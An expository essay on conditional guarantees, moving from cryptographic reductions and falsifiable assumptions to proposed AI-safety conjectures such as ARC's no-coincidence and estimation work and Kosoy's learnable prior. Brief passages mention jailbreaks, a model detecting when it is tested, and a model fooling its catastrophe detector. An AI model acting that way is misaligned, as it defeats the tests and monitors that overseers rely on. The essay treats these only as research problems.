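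Let N = 77, which is 7 × 11. Modulo 77, the number 9 has the square root 3, but 52 is also a square root, because 52² = 2,704 = 35 × 77 + 9. So 52² − 3², which equals (52 − 3) × (52 + 3), or 49 × 55, is a multiple of 77. Neither 49 nor 55 is a multiple of 77, so one of them must contain the factor 7 and the other the factor 11. The greatest common divisor of 49 and 77 is 7, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly even for numbers with thousands of digits. Two sufficiently different square roots of the same number can therefore be used to factor N.

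Now suppose somebody has a program that finds a square root of any square modulo N. It doesn't matter how the program works. Anyone can use it to factor N as follows.

1. Pick a random number x below N that has no factor in common with N, and compute y = x² modulo N.
2. Give y to the program and get back a square root r.
3. If r is x or N − x, start again. Otherwise, compute gcd(r − x, N), which is p or q.

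Each attempt works with probability one half, because every such y has exactly four square roots. For y = 9 they are 3, 25, 52 and 74, since 9 has two square roots modulo 7 and two modulo 11, which makes four combinations. The program is given only y, so all four are equally likely to have been x. If it returns 3, the attempt fails when x was 3 or 74. If x was 25, then gcd(25 − 3, 77) = 11, and if x was 52, then gcd(52 − 3, 77) = 7. The probability is the same whichever root the program returns. After 20 attempts, the chance of not having factored N is less than one in a million.

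The reduction also works with an unreliable program. If the program finds roots for only 1 per cent of squares, factoring N takes about 200 attempts on average. Because x is random, y is a random square, so each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding a root. This avoids the difficulty Barak describes.

The result is a conditional theorem that if factoring is hard, then finding square roots modulo N is also hard. It applies to every possible method of finding them.

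But the proof applies only to the game as specified, in which the adversary sees N and y. If the adversary can persuade the owner of the key to find square roots on request, the adversary can use the owner in place of the program and attack N by the method in the proof. The adversary sends the square of a random x and has an even chance of factoring N with the root that comes back. Practical signature schemes based on squaring first scramble each message with a public function, so that the adversary can't choose the number whose root the owner finds.

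### Many systems on one conjecture

Cryptographers can base many products on the same conjecture. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. If factoring is hard, multiplying two large primes is a one-way function. If any one-way function exists, cryptographers know how to build private-key encryption and digital signatures from it.

The construction of private-key encryption uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed how to make a generator from any one-way function. Naor calls this one of the outstanding results in the foundations of cryptography.

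Two people who share a seed can both compute the long string. The sender flips each bit of a message where the string has a 1, and the receiver flips those bits back. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that the message is "yes" or "no" and can tell which from the encrypted version 60 per cent of the time. If the string were truly random, the encrypted message would carry no information and the eavesdropper would be right half the time. Counting the correct guesses over a thousand messages, about 600 against 500, would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random strings. Håstad and colleagues proved that such a test would give a way of reversing the one-way function.

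Resting many cryptographic systems on a few conjectures saves a lot of work, because people looking for weaknesses can study a few mathematical problems rather than thousands of separate designs. It also concentrates the risk, and in a project description on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, researchers call each conjecture a single point of failure for a large share of cryptographic systems.

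Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, seems to need stronger conjectures. Barak points out that standard reductions can't derive it from private-key encryption, and that people have studied only a handful of public-key constructions closely enough to have some confidence in them. All of these use problems with algebraic or geometric structure. He worries that the structure that makes public-key encryption possible also makes it easier to break with a clever algorithm.

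### From the hardest cases to random ones

A problem can be very hard in its worst cases but easy on most random inputs. For some problems, a reduction rules this out. In the discrete logarithm problem, for example, a prime P and a number g are fixed, and the task is to find a from g^a modulo P. Suppose a method works on only 1 per cent of inputs, and somebody needs to solve an input on which it fails. They can multiply that input by g^r, for a random r, to get a random input whose answer is a + r. If the method solves the new input, they subtract r to get a. If it doesn't, they try another r, and they need about 100 attempts on average. So for a given P and g, no input is much harder than a typical one.

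That reduction does not extend to other primes, some of which may be easier than others. Lattices allow a stronger result. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, made up of all sums of whole-number multiples of n given vectors. Finding the shortest vector between two grid points is easy in two dimensions and seems extremely hard in several hundred. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai described a way of generating random lattices such that anyone who could find short vectors in a reasonable share of them could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice of some smaller dimension, including the hardest.

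In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. Regev built public-key encryption on this problem. His reduction turns any efficient method of solving random cases into a quantum algorithm for approximately solving the hardest cases of certain lattice problems, so the encryption's security guarantee rests on the conjecture that those problems are hard even for quantum computers.

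These theorems remove the worry, which remains for factoring, that the chosen method of generating keys might tend to produce easy cases. But they don't reduce cryptography to P ≠ NP. Barak explains that finding a vector extremely close in length to a lattice's shortest is NP-hard, but public-key encryption needs it to be hard to find one within a factor of somewhat more than √n of the shortest, where n is the lattice's dimension. In 400 dimensions, that factor is more than 20. This second task has additional structure and is probably not NP-hard.

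### How much security a reduction buys

A reduction turns an attack into a solution of the underlying problem, but the solution may take much more work than the attack, or succeed much less often. A reduction is tight if this difference is small. The reduction from factoring to square roots is tight because it needs only two attempts on average.

Many other reductions are loose. In a typical proof for a signature scheme, the reduction has to guess which of the messages the adversary considers will carry the forged signature. If the adversary considers a billion messages, about 2^30, the guess is right once in a billion times. If the underlying problem takes 2^128 steps to solve, the theorem then rules out only forgeries that take fewer than about 2^98 steps. To guarantee the full 2^128, the designer would need a problem that takes 2^158 steps, which means longer keys and slower signatures.

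The loss can be worse. If the reduction squares the running time, an attack that takes 2^64 steps yields a solution that takes 2^128 steps, which doesn't contradict the conjecture. A machine running a trillion steps a second would finish the attack in about seven months. Such an attack may not exist, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Naor states his assumptions with explicit values of n, t and ε, but considers the choice between this and an asymptotic statement mostly a matter of style. The values matter a good deal to somebody with a single system of fixed size, because a correct regret bound can still require 29,000 years of experience, and a reduction can be correct but loose enough to leave room for a practical attack.

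### Which conjectures deserve trust

Naor begins with a fictional conversation between two cryptographers. Alice has invented a signature scheme, and Bob asks what assumption it relies on. She describes a new function and assumes that nobody who has seen many of its outputs can produce another valid one. This is almost the same as assuming the scheme is secure, so a proof based on it gives Bob no extra reason to trust the scheme.

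Naor's remedy is to ask how somebody could show that an assumption is false. Ideally, the designer can publish a short challenge that a successful attacker could solve, with a solution anyone could check quickly. For factoring, the designer publishes a number N, and anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. But the assumption might fail for only one number in a million, and a challenge with a single N would almost certainly miss those numbers. Naor therefore proposes publishing a short rule that millions of numbers satisfy and accepting the factors of any one of them.

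He calls an assumption with such a challenge efficiently falsifiable. The claim that a signature scheme is secure usually doesn't qualify, because the adversary in the security game chooses messages as it goes along, so nobody can publish the exchanges in advance. Checking an alleged attack therefore means running the attacker's program. Reducing a scheme's security to factoring is valuable partly because it replaces such a claim with one that is easier to refute.

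Some assumptions are even harder to refute. One of Naor's examples involves two public numbers, g and h. The assumption is that if a program can produce g and h raised to the same power, another program can produce the same results and also state the power. To refute this, a critic would have to show that the second program doesn't exist, and Naor knows of no challenge that would settle the question.

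A useful assumption should also be simpler than the system it supports, and independent of it. If designers tailor a new assumption to every scheme, nobody else has much reason to study those assumptions. But mathematicians with no interest in digital signatures may still spend years looking for faster ways to solve a problem such as factoring.

Naor acknowledges that years of failed attempts to refute a conjecture are a major reason to trust it, although his classification doesn't measure them. Falsifiability makes such a record possible, and AI may now lengthen it quickly. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is a perfect time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is in the middle of replacing its public-key algorithms. He expects people to gain real confidence in the hard problems that survive, unless AI systems break them all.

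Cryptographers don't always meet these standards. When Naor wrote, block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt data in bulk, were several orders of magnitude faster than anything based on factoring. But he could find no assumption behind them simpler than "this scheme is secure". People trust AES because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Reductions therefore support only part of the cryptography people use.

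### The same method for AI

Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that she would settle for "rigorous and strongly supported conjectures" where an AI design cannot be proved aligned. She told Petillo that the conjectures behind a conditional guarantee could have very strong evidence in their favour, as those in cryptography do.

To copy cryptography's method, AI safety would need its own game, conjecture and reduction. The game would have to specify what the AI system can see and do, what anyone trying to misuse it can do, and exactly which outcomes count as failure. The conjecture might be about how training behaves, or about what a human judge can reliably assess. The reduction would be a procedure for turning any failure of the system into a refutation of the conjecture. With all three, people who disagreed about a system's safety could argue about a few short statements and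 try to refute them.

Defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, often look convincing until somebody designs an attack specifically for them. *A perspective on AI safety*, a short statement of research interests, proposes starting from the most stable empirical findings about large models and stating them as explicit assumptions. Candidates include scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, and findings about how networks represent concepts internally. Researchers would then specify the attacker and the security goal, derive a defence whose guarantee is only as strong as the assumptions, and have people try to break it. If a defence failed, they could find out whether the algorithm was wrong or the assumption was false.

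The distinction between average and worst cases matters here too. Suppose that, on ordinary requests, a certain pattern of activity appears inside a model in 99.9 per cent of the cases where the model is about to give dangerous instructions. Assuming this might support a guarantee about accidents, but not one against an attacker, who can search for requests among the remaining 0.1 per cent. For that, researchers would have to assume that the pattern appears every time the model is about to give dangerous instructions, and a single counterexample would refute that assumption.

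In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, UK AISI takes the view that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as empirical observations. Some of the theorems it wants to improve are already conditional. One, about debate between AI systems, assumes that the evidence for a claim comes in independent pieces, and UK AISI asks how to test this for a given topic.

Stating the gaps precisely might also attract specialists from other fields, as factoring attracted number theorists. UK AISI's alignment team expects that many gaps in current safety arguments can become well-defined problems within existing fields. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson describes coming to alignment after about 25 years of research on quantum computing. He now leads a group that looks for ways to apply theoretical computer science to alignment.

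Kosoy's warning about the user whose password is their birthday would apply even if the conjectures were true and the reductions tight. The proof about square roots assumes that every N comes from random primes. If two cheap devices draw on the same poor source of randomness, one may choose 77 and the other 91. Computing their gcd, 7, reveals the factors of both numbers without any progress in factoring. Naor mentions attacks that measure a device's power consumption or timing, which the mathematical definitions of his day mostly ignored. He also wanted falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do, since people often call the user the weakest link. AI safety would depend much more on such assumptions, because many proposed guarantees rely on a person to give advice, demonstrate a task or judge an argument.

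## Conjectures proposed as a basis for guarantees about trained networks

Researchers who want a conditional guarantee about trained neural networks have far fewer conjectures to choose from than cryptographers, who can rely on the presumed hardness of factoring or lattice problems. The most precise candidate, from 2025, is that surprising behaviour in a computation always has a reason that can be written down. Another is that some class of possible worlds is broad enough to include ours and still allows efficient learning. The remaining candidates are about which networks training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

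### Coincidences that ought to have a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians often believe unproved statements. Most think, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent, they would expect somebody to find an explanation. Gowers's principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

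In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman proposes a version of the no-coincidence principle that is precise enough to be true or false. The centre, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to apply the principle to neural networks. A trained network fits its training data far better than a network with random weights, which is also too surprising to be a coincidence.

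The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are simpler than networks. A reversible circuit passes a string of bits through a series of gates and never maps two different inputs to the same output. The circuits in the conjecture map 3n bits to 3n bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit that thoroughly scrambles its input is extremely unlikely to have property P by chance. If n = 10, about a million 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,000 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have property P, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

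Neyman's conjecture is that there is an efficient program, the verifier, that takes a circuit and an "advice string" and accepts or rejects, in such a way that

1. for every circuit with property P, some advice string of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit) makes the verifier accept;
2. for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The advice should describe whatever structure gives the circuit its property. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be that each wire passes through one NOT gate and nothing else.

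The verifier may make mistakes on the other 1 per cent. If it had to reject every circuit without property P, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that whenever an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

Some mistakes are also unavoidable if the advice describes only structure. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then don't affect property P, so there are 2^n cases to consider, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of violating it. About 37 per cent of such circuits have the property by luck, and the verifier must accept them. But the only structure the advice can describe is the unchanged bits, which the other 63 per cent also have, so the verifier will wrongly accept those too. Such circuits are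 very rare among random ones, so the 1 per cent allowance easily covers these mistakes.

Neyman chose this property after simpler ones had failed. The centre first considered the property that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But a verifier could test this on a few random inputs without any advice, and many kinds of deep random circuit output the same bit on nearly every input. Random inputs are little help in checking property P. When n = 100, a circuit that scrambles its inputs thoroughly violates P on about one in 10^30 of the relevant inputs, so a verifier that tried a billion of them would almost certainly find no violation.

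An accepted advice string is a heuristic argument. It makes it plausible that the circuit has property P, but the circuit may still turn out to lack it. People make similar arguments about prime numbers when they treat them as if they occurred at random. Not every coincidence needs an explanation, though. Jacob Hilton, also at the centre, suggests taking into account how many coincidences one could have looked for. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no special reason.

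There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in some experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had a structure that made it obvious at a glance why the property held, though small circuits have little room for complicated reasons. A separate post, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, offers a proof that a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions, given a plausible extra assumption. This result makes the exact wording less important but doesn't make the conjecture more likely to be true.

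Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every efficient verifier fails. This would be hard to do unconditionally, because if NP = coNP, some verifier never makes a mistake. An unconditional refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation that assumes another conjecture, perhaps one from cryptography, is more realistic. Proving the conjecture seems as hard as refuting it unconditionally. The centre suspects that the conjecture, if true, doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

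The conjecture might also be true for an uninteresting reason. For instance, a verifier could meet both conditions by clever sampling, without using any structure. The centre would then look for a better statement of the conjecture. It thinks this outcome is more likely than the conjecture being false for an uninteresting reason. If the conjecture proved false for a good reason, the centre might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

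Even if true, the computational no-coincidence conjecture would fall far short of a guarantee about a language model. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, treat it as a test of how far people can hope to understand AI systems by examining their internals. Its truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can understand may be common, and some are probably inside AI models.

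Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version for neural networks. It replaces the random circuit with a random network, and property P with the property that no input from a certain set makes every output negative. This property is a surprising coincidence only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that, in very wide and deep random networks, near-independence requires the activation function (the simple nonlinear function that each artificial neuron applies to its input) to average zero over inputs from a standard bell curve. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

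### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The centre wants to use heuristic arguments mainly to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic. Developers usually estimate a failure rate by sampling, where they run the model on many random inputs and count the failures. If the model fails on one in a trillion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly include no failures.

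The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. Multiplying the rates gives a catastrophe probability of 1 in 10^18. Measuring the three rates separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

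The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. If the second condition always holds when the first does, the true rate is 1 in 10^12, a million times higher. Someone making a heuristic argument presumes independence at first and revises the estimate when somebody points out a connection. How far to trust the result therefore depends on whether somebody would have noticed the connections that matter. The no-coincidence conjecture is encouraging because it implies, at least for circuits, that somebody could always point out a connection large enough to matter.

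The centre now works mainly on a related conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights and an explanation of their structure, and estimates the network's average output. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to people. The estimator may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its squared error must be no more than sampling would give with that many runs:

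average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the network's output.

If the estimator had to answer only one question about a network, the explanation could just contain the answer. The full statement therefore gives the network an extra random input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over contexts.

Sampling already meets these limits on time and error, so the principle would be trivial without a further condition. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it derives the answer from the network's structure and never extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a mechanistic estimator's only explanation is a crude argument that the average output is zero, and the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. The estimator should count those hundred outputs but still use an average of zero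 for the remaining inputs. The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the general principle, but researchers can test it in particular cases where they agree on what counts as mechanistic.

A further version concerns finding the explanation. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that tracks the training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two take equally long, explaining a model doubles the total computing time, which the centre considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

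### What the centre has achieved so far

By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had a mechanistic algorithm for estimating what share of a sphere lies on the correct side of many random planes. It had also adapted the method to two other problems, including estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* sets out the more general method behind these results.

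The main result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The task is to use a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

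Their method describes the activity of each layer by its cumulants, which are statistics that summarise a distribution, and never runs the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the individual neurons, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a multidimensional bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. It must approximate at each activation function, and it ignores cumulants above some order K. In a random network of width n, the squared error shrinks as 1/n^K, so doubling the width with K = 3 cuts it to about an eighth.

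Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version reaches a target error about n times faster than sampling if the target is small enough, ignoring constant factors. The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so the error for an individual network may be larger.

They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, taking the results of about 17 billion runs of each network as the true answer. With two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, and with four layers about 10 to 100 times better. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Even for shallower networks, the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

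The results on rare events bear most directly on safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, their method had a typical error under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. It beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. Sampling with the same budget would usually produce no such event, and would do worse than guessing zero.

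Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. They did this by reducing the estimated error, without showing the network any examples. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In principle, a developer could train a model this way to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the training data. The centre has also opened the estimation problem to the public. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* invites entrants to predict the average activity of every hidden neuron in a random ReLU network within a fixed computing budget, using any method, including sampling.

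None of this yet applies to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which the centre expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights.

Training can create structure that the present method ignores. Suppose 19 neurons are on or off at random, and a twentieth is on whenever an odd number of them are on. Any 19 of the 20 neurons look independent, so their dependence first appears in the cumulants of order 20. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10^48 of those. A random network is very unlikely to contain such a group of neurons, but training could produce one if it were useful. Somebody would then have to specify which neurons the estimator should check.

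Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If somebody scrambled a model's weights this way, no method that reads only the finished weights would work. The centre therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists what ARC's whole plan needs and openly describes the gaps.

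- The plan needs estimators for many kinds of network. The centre has good ones for certain random problems.
- It needs tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice for the estimator. The centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.
- It needs a way to handle real inputs, such as people's requests to a chatbot, in place of random numbers. The centre has spent very little time on this but now regards it as a series of well-defined technical questions.
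- It needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour. The overview calls this the most neglected part.
- It would also benefit from a way to detect when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons. Nobody has managed to turn this hope into a precise conjecture.

The overview's best guess is that advice should be a compressed description. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed are a complete and very short description of the finished network. But recovering the network from them takes an enormous amount of computation, so the estimator would also need longer descriptions that take less time to use.

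### A class of worlds that is rich but learnable

Kosoy's conjecture is about the prior that a Bayesian learner needs, which is the set of probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. She hopes that there is a prior between AIXI's, which is impossible to use, and those that cover only very simple worlds. She calls it a frugal universal prior and sets out four requirements for it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

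1. It gives higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For every hypothesis, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy.
4. If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

The fourth requirement probably implies the third. AIXI's prior meets only the first two, while a prior over worlds with a short list of states meets the last two but fails the second.

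To find such a prior, Kosoy looks for a language that describes the world as a combination of parts. A hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10^100 combined states, but if the objects don't affect one another, a description can treat each one separately and list only 1,000 states. She suspects that compositionality, the way complex things are made of simpler ones, is the main thing missing from current learning theory.

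She has three candidate languages. The most concrete is compositional polytope-MDPs, which has two ways of combining models. The first joins parts that don't interact, although real objects often do. The second nests fast processes inside slow ones, as when a traveller chooses a route between cities and then finds a way through the streets of each. An algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, which meets the third requirement. Regret bounds for this language had yet to be derived in 2023.

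The second language, string machines, builds models from diagrams of boxes and wires. In its full form it can express any computer program, which is too much, so the problem is how much to restrict it. The third, infra-Bayesian logic, combines logic with probability, but Kosoy hadn't fully defined what its statements mean.

Her group has also worked on simpler problems that might lead towards the prior. Kosoy began by studying how to predict sequences that follow a fixed rule, which led her to ambiguous online learning, where a learner may give several possible answers instead of one. Another line of work applies infra-Bayesianism to robust decisions. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions, and the learner aims for a result that is guaranteed whichever of them is correct. Using sets allows a weaker form of realizability, because the true world only has to be compatible with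 some hypothesis. Kosoy has analysed regret for a simple version in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards.

Kosoy thinks it is plausible that deep learning already learns with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a theorem about the prior might also apply to networks that engineers can already train. The evidence is indirect, because training's success on real problems suggests that the world has some learnable structure, but nobody has shown that it is the structure Kosoy is looking for. She doesn't prioritise deep learning theory in her own work, partly because many academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

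Nobody could refute the conjecture as it stands, because "rich enough for the real world" has no precise meaning. A specific proposed prior could fail, and cryptography suggests one way. A world could produce a long string of bits with a pseudorandom generator and reward the agent for predicting each one. Such a world takes a few hundred bits to describe and is quick to simulate. An agent that knows the seed is always right, but if the generator is secure, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, so its regret grows in proportion to time. If secure generators exist, a frugal universal prior must therefore leave out some worlds that are simple and quick to compute, and Kosoy has to hope that nothing important in the real world resembles them.

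### Which networks training prefers

The simplest guarantee for a finite class of rules requires about a trillion examples for a modest network, because it has to hold even if the learner picks the worst network that fits them. A conjecture about which networks training tends to produce could greatly reduce that number.

To see how, give each rule h a weight p(h) before looking at any data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The earlier argument allowed every rule the same chance of fitting the examples by luck. If it instead allows rule h a chance of δ × p(h), the total chance of failure is still at most δ. A rule that fits all m examples then has an error rate of at most ε if

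m ≥ (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If the weights favour rules with short descriptions, and training finds a network with a ten-million-bit description, that network has a weight of 2^(−10,000,000). The number of examples needed for an error rate of one in a hundred then falls from 1.1 trillion to about 700 million.

A useful conjecture would therefore be that a particular training method, on a particular kind of data, nearly always finds a network with at least a certain weight. Anyone could confirm this for a single network by producing a short description of it. Refuting it would be harder, because failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. Even if the conjecture were true, the guarantee would cover only the average error on inputs like those in training.

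Theorists best understand which kinds of functions networks tend to compute before training. Dunbar and Aaronson use a formula by which a wide random ReLU network raises the correlation between two inputs from 0.5 to about 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, so different inputs become increasingly alike. With the shifted version of ReLU, the correlation falls to 0.43 and then 0.36. Dunbar and Aaronson point out that this agrees with earlier work in which ReLU networks tended to compute simple functions and tanh networks tended to compute complicated ones. A general conjecture that neural networks tend towards simple solutions would therefore be too broad, and would have to specify at least the activation function.

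*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions singular learning theory as an interesting approach. The theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with what happens as data accumulate. It measures how much of the space of possible weights gives a nearly perfect fit. Suppose a network has a single weight, w. If its error is w², the error stays below one in 100 million for values of w between −0.0001 and 0.0001. If its error is w⁴, it stays that low between −0.01 and 0.01, a range 100 times as wide.

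A Bayesian learner that starts with no preference between the two cases will favour the wider range by a factor of about 100 after 100 million examples. Watanabe's theorems make this precise for models with many weights. Among solutions that fit equally well, the learner prefers those that occupy more of the space, which in many cases are the simpler ones.

Developers train large networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error on a few examples, because Bayesian learning would be far too slow. Applying Watanabe's theorems to these networks therefore requires a conjecture that training reaches roughly the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, and researchers haven't agreed on an exact statement of it. The preferred solution also need not be the safe one. Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, but one behaves badly in situations that the data don't cover.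 If that network occupies more of the space of possible weights, the theory predicts that training will find it.

### A conditional safety theorem and its gaps

Conjectures in cryptography are typically that no efficient method exists for some task, such as factoring. Most of those proposed for AI are instead that a method exists, or that the world is favourable enough for a method to work. The no-coincidence conjecture is that a verifier exists, Kosoy's conjecture is that a suitable prior exists, and the conjectures about training are that it finds good solutions.

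With a claim of this sort, a conditional safety theorem might look as follows. It is based on the centre's plan, with numbers chosen for illustration. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and C a detector that labels each output of the model as catastrophic or not. Let p be the true probability that C labels the output as catastrophic for a random input from D. Suppose that

1. with probability at least 99 per cent over the randomness of training, p is at most twice the estimator's figure plus 10^(−15);
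2. when people use the model, no set of inputs is more than κ = 1,000 times as likely as it is under D;
3. C labels every catastrophic output as catastrophic.

The developer releases the model only if the estimate is 10^(−15) or less. Under this rule, there is at most a 1 per cent probability that the developer releases a model whose chance of causing a catastrophe in a billion uses is above 0.3 per cent.

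The proof is simple arithmetic. The first premise gives p ≤ 3 × 10^(−15). By the other two, the chance of catastrophe in a single use is at most 1,000p, or 3 × 10^(−12), so the chance over a billion uses is at most 0.003. All the difficulty lies in the premises, most of which contain something that nobody knows how to supply.

| Part of the theorem | What might go there | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training method | The developer's code, data and random seed | Exactly known |
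| Estimator | A cumulant method, with advice gathered during training | Good results for wide, shallow random networks; no accepted content for trained ones |
| Distribution D | A mathematical description of people's requests | No accepted content; the theorems use bell-curve inputs |
| Limit κ on how inputs change | A bound on how much more common dangerous inputs become in use | No accepted content |
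| Detector C | A group of language models that inspects each output | A stopgap; no accepted definition of catastrophe |

The matching sampling principle is not enough to establish the first premise. Sampling could establish it only with about 5 × 10^15 runs and no failures, and an estimator that merely matched sampling would give no better assurance for the same computing time. The centre hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure to exploit. It hasn't stated how much better, although the theorem requires a specific figure.

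The second premise fails against an attacker. If a harmful request has a probability of 10^(−20) under D and somebody types it in deliberately, κ is 10^20 and the bound is too loose to be useful. The centre proposes searching for the distribution on which the model does worst and training against it, so that D already includes the attacker's inputs. On the third premise, the centre admits that a model cleverer than the detector could find ways to fool it.

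Kosoy's conjecture would instead lead to a regret bound. It would assume that the true world is compatible with a hypothesis in the frugal universal prior, that the world has no traps or the agent has a sane adviser, and that training a particular network does about as well as the efficient learner in her fourth requirement. Delegative reinforcement learning already defines a sane adviser exactly, but there is no accepted definition of the prior or accepted statement of the link with deep learning. Someone would still have to choose a reward for which a high score means that people are safe.

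## The case for assurance from testing, or from checking outputs

A conditional safety theorem for a trained network would need an estimator, a mathematical description of the network's inputs and a definition of catastrophe, and nobody can yet supply any of these. Critics of proofs about learners doubt that anybody will supply them in time. They would rather test the finished system, surround it with safeguards or check each output, all of which can be done without a theory of why training works.

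### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. A developer tries it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source and sees no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After a clean run, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

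p ≤ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. The calculation doesn't use the size of the network or the method of training, so it applies even to a system that nobody understands.

For rarer failures, the number of trials soon becomes impractical. Bounding the failure rate at one in a trillion takes three trillion trials without a failure, and 10,000 machines, each running one trial a second, would need more than nine years to complete them.

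The trials also have to be representative. Suppose one request in a thousand is of a kind the developer never thought to test, and the system fails on every such request. The system could then pass three million trials and still fail on 1 in 1,000 requests in actual use, and more trials of the same sort wouldn't reveal this. A model that can tell when it is being tested creates the same problem.

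Developers need far fewer tests if they know which kinds of request can cause dangerous failures. Suppose all such failures fall within a known slice that makes up one request in 10,000. An overall failure rate of one in a million then corresponds to a rate of one in 100 within the slice, so 300 trials there without a failure give as much assurance as three million spread over all requests. This holds only if developers know that the failures are confined to the slice.

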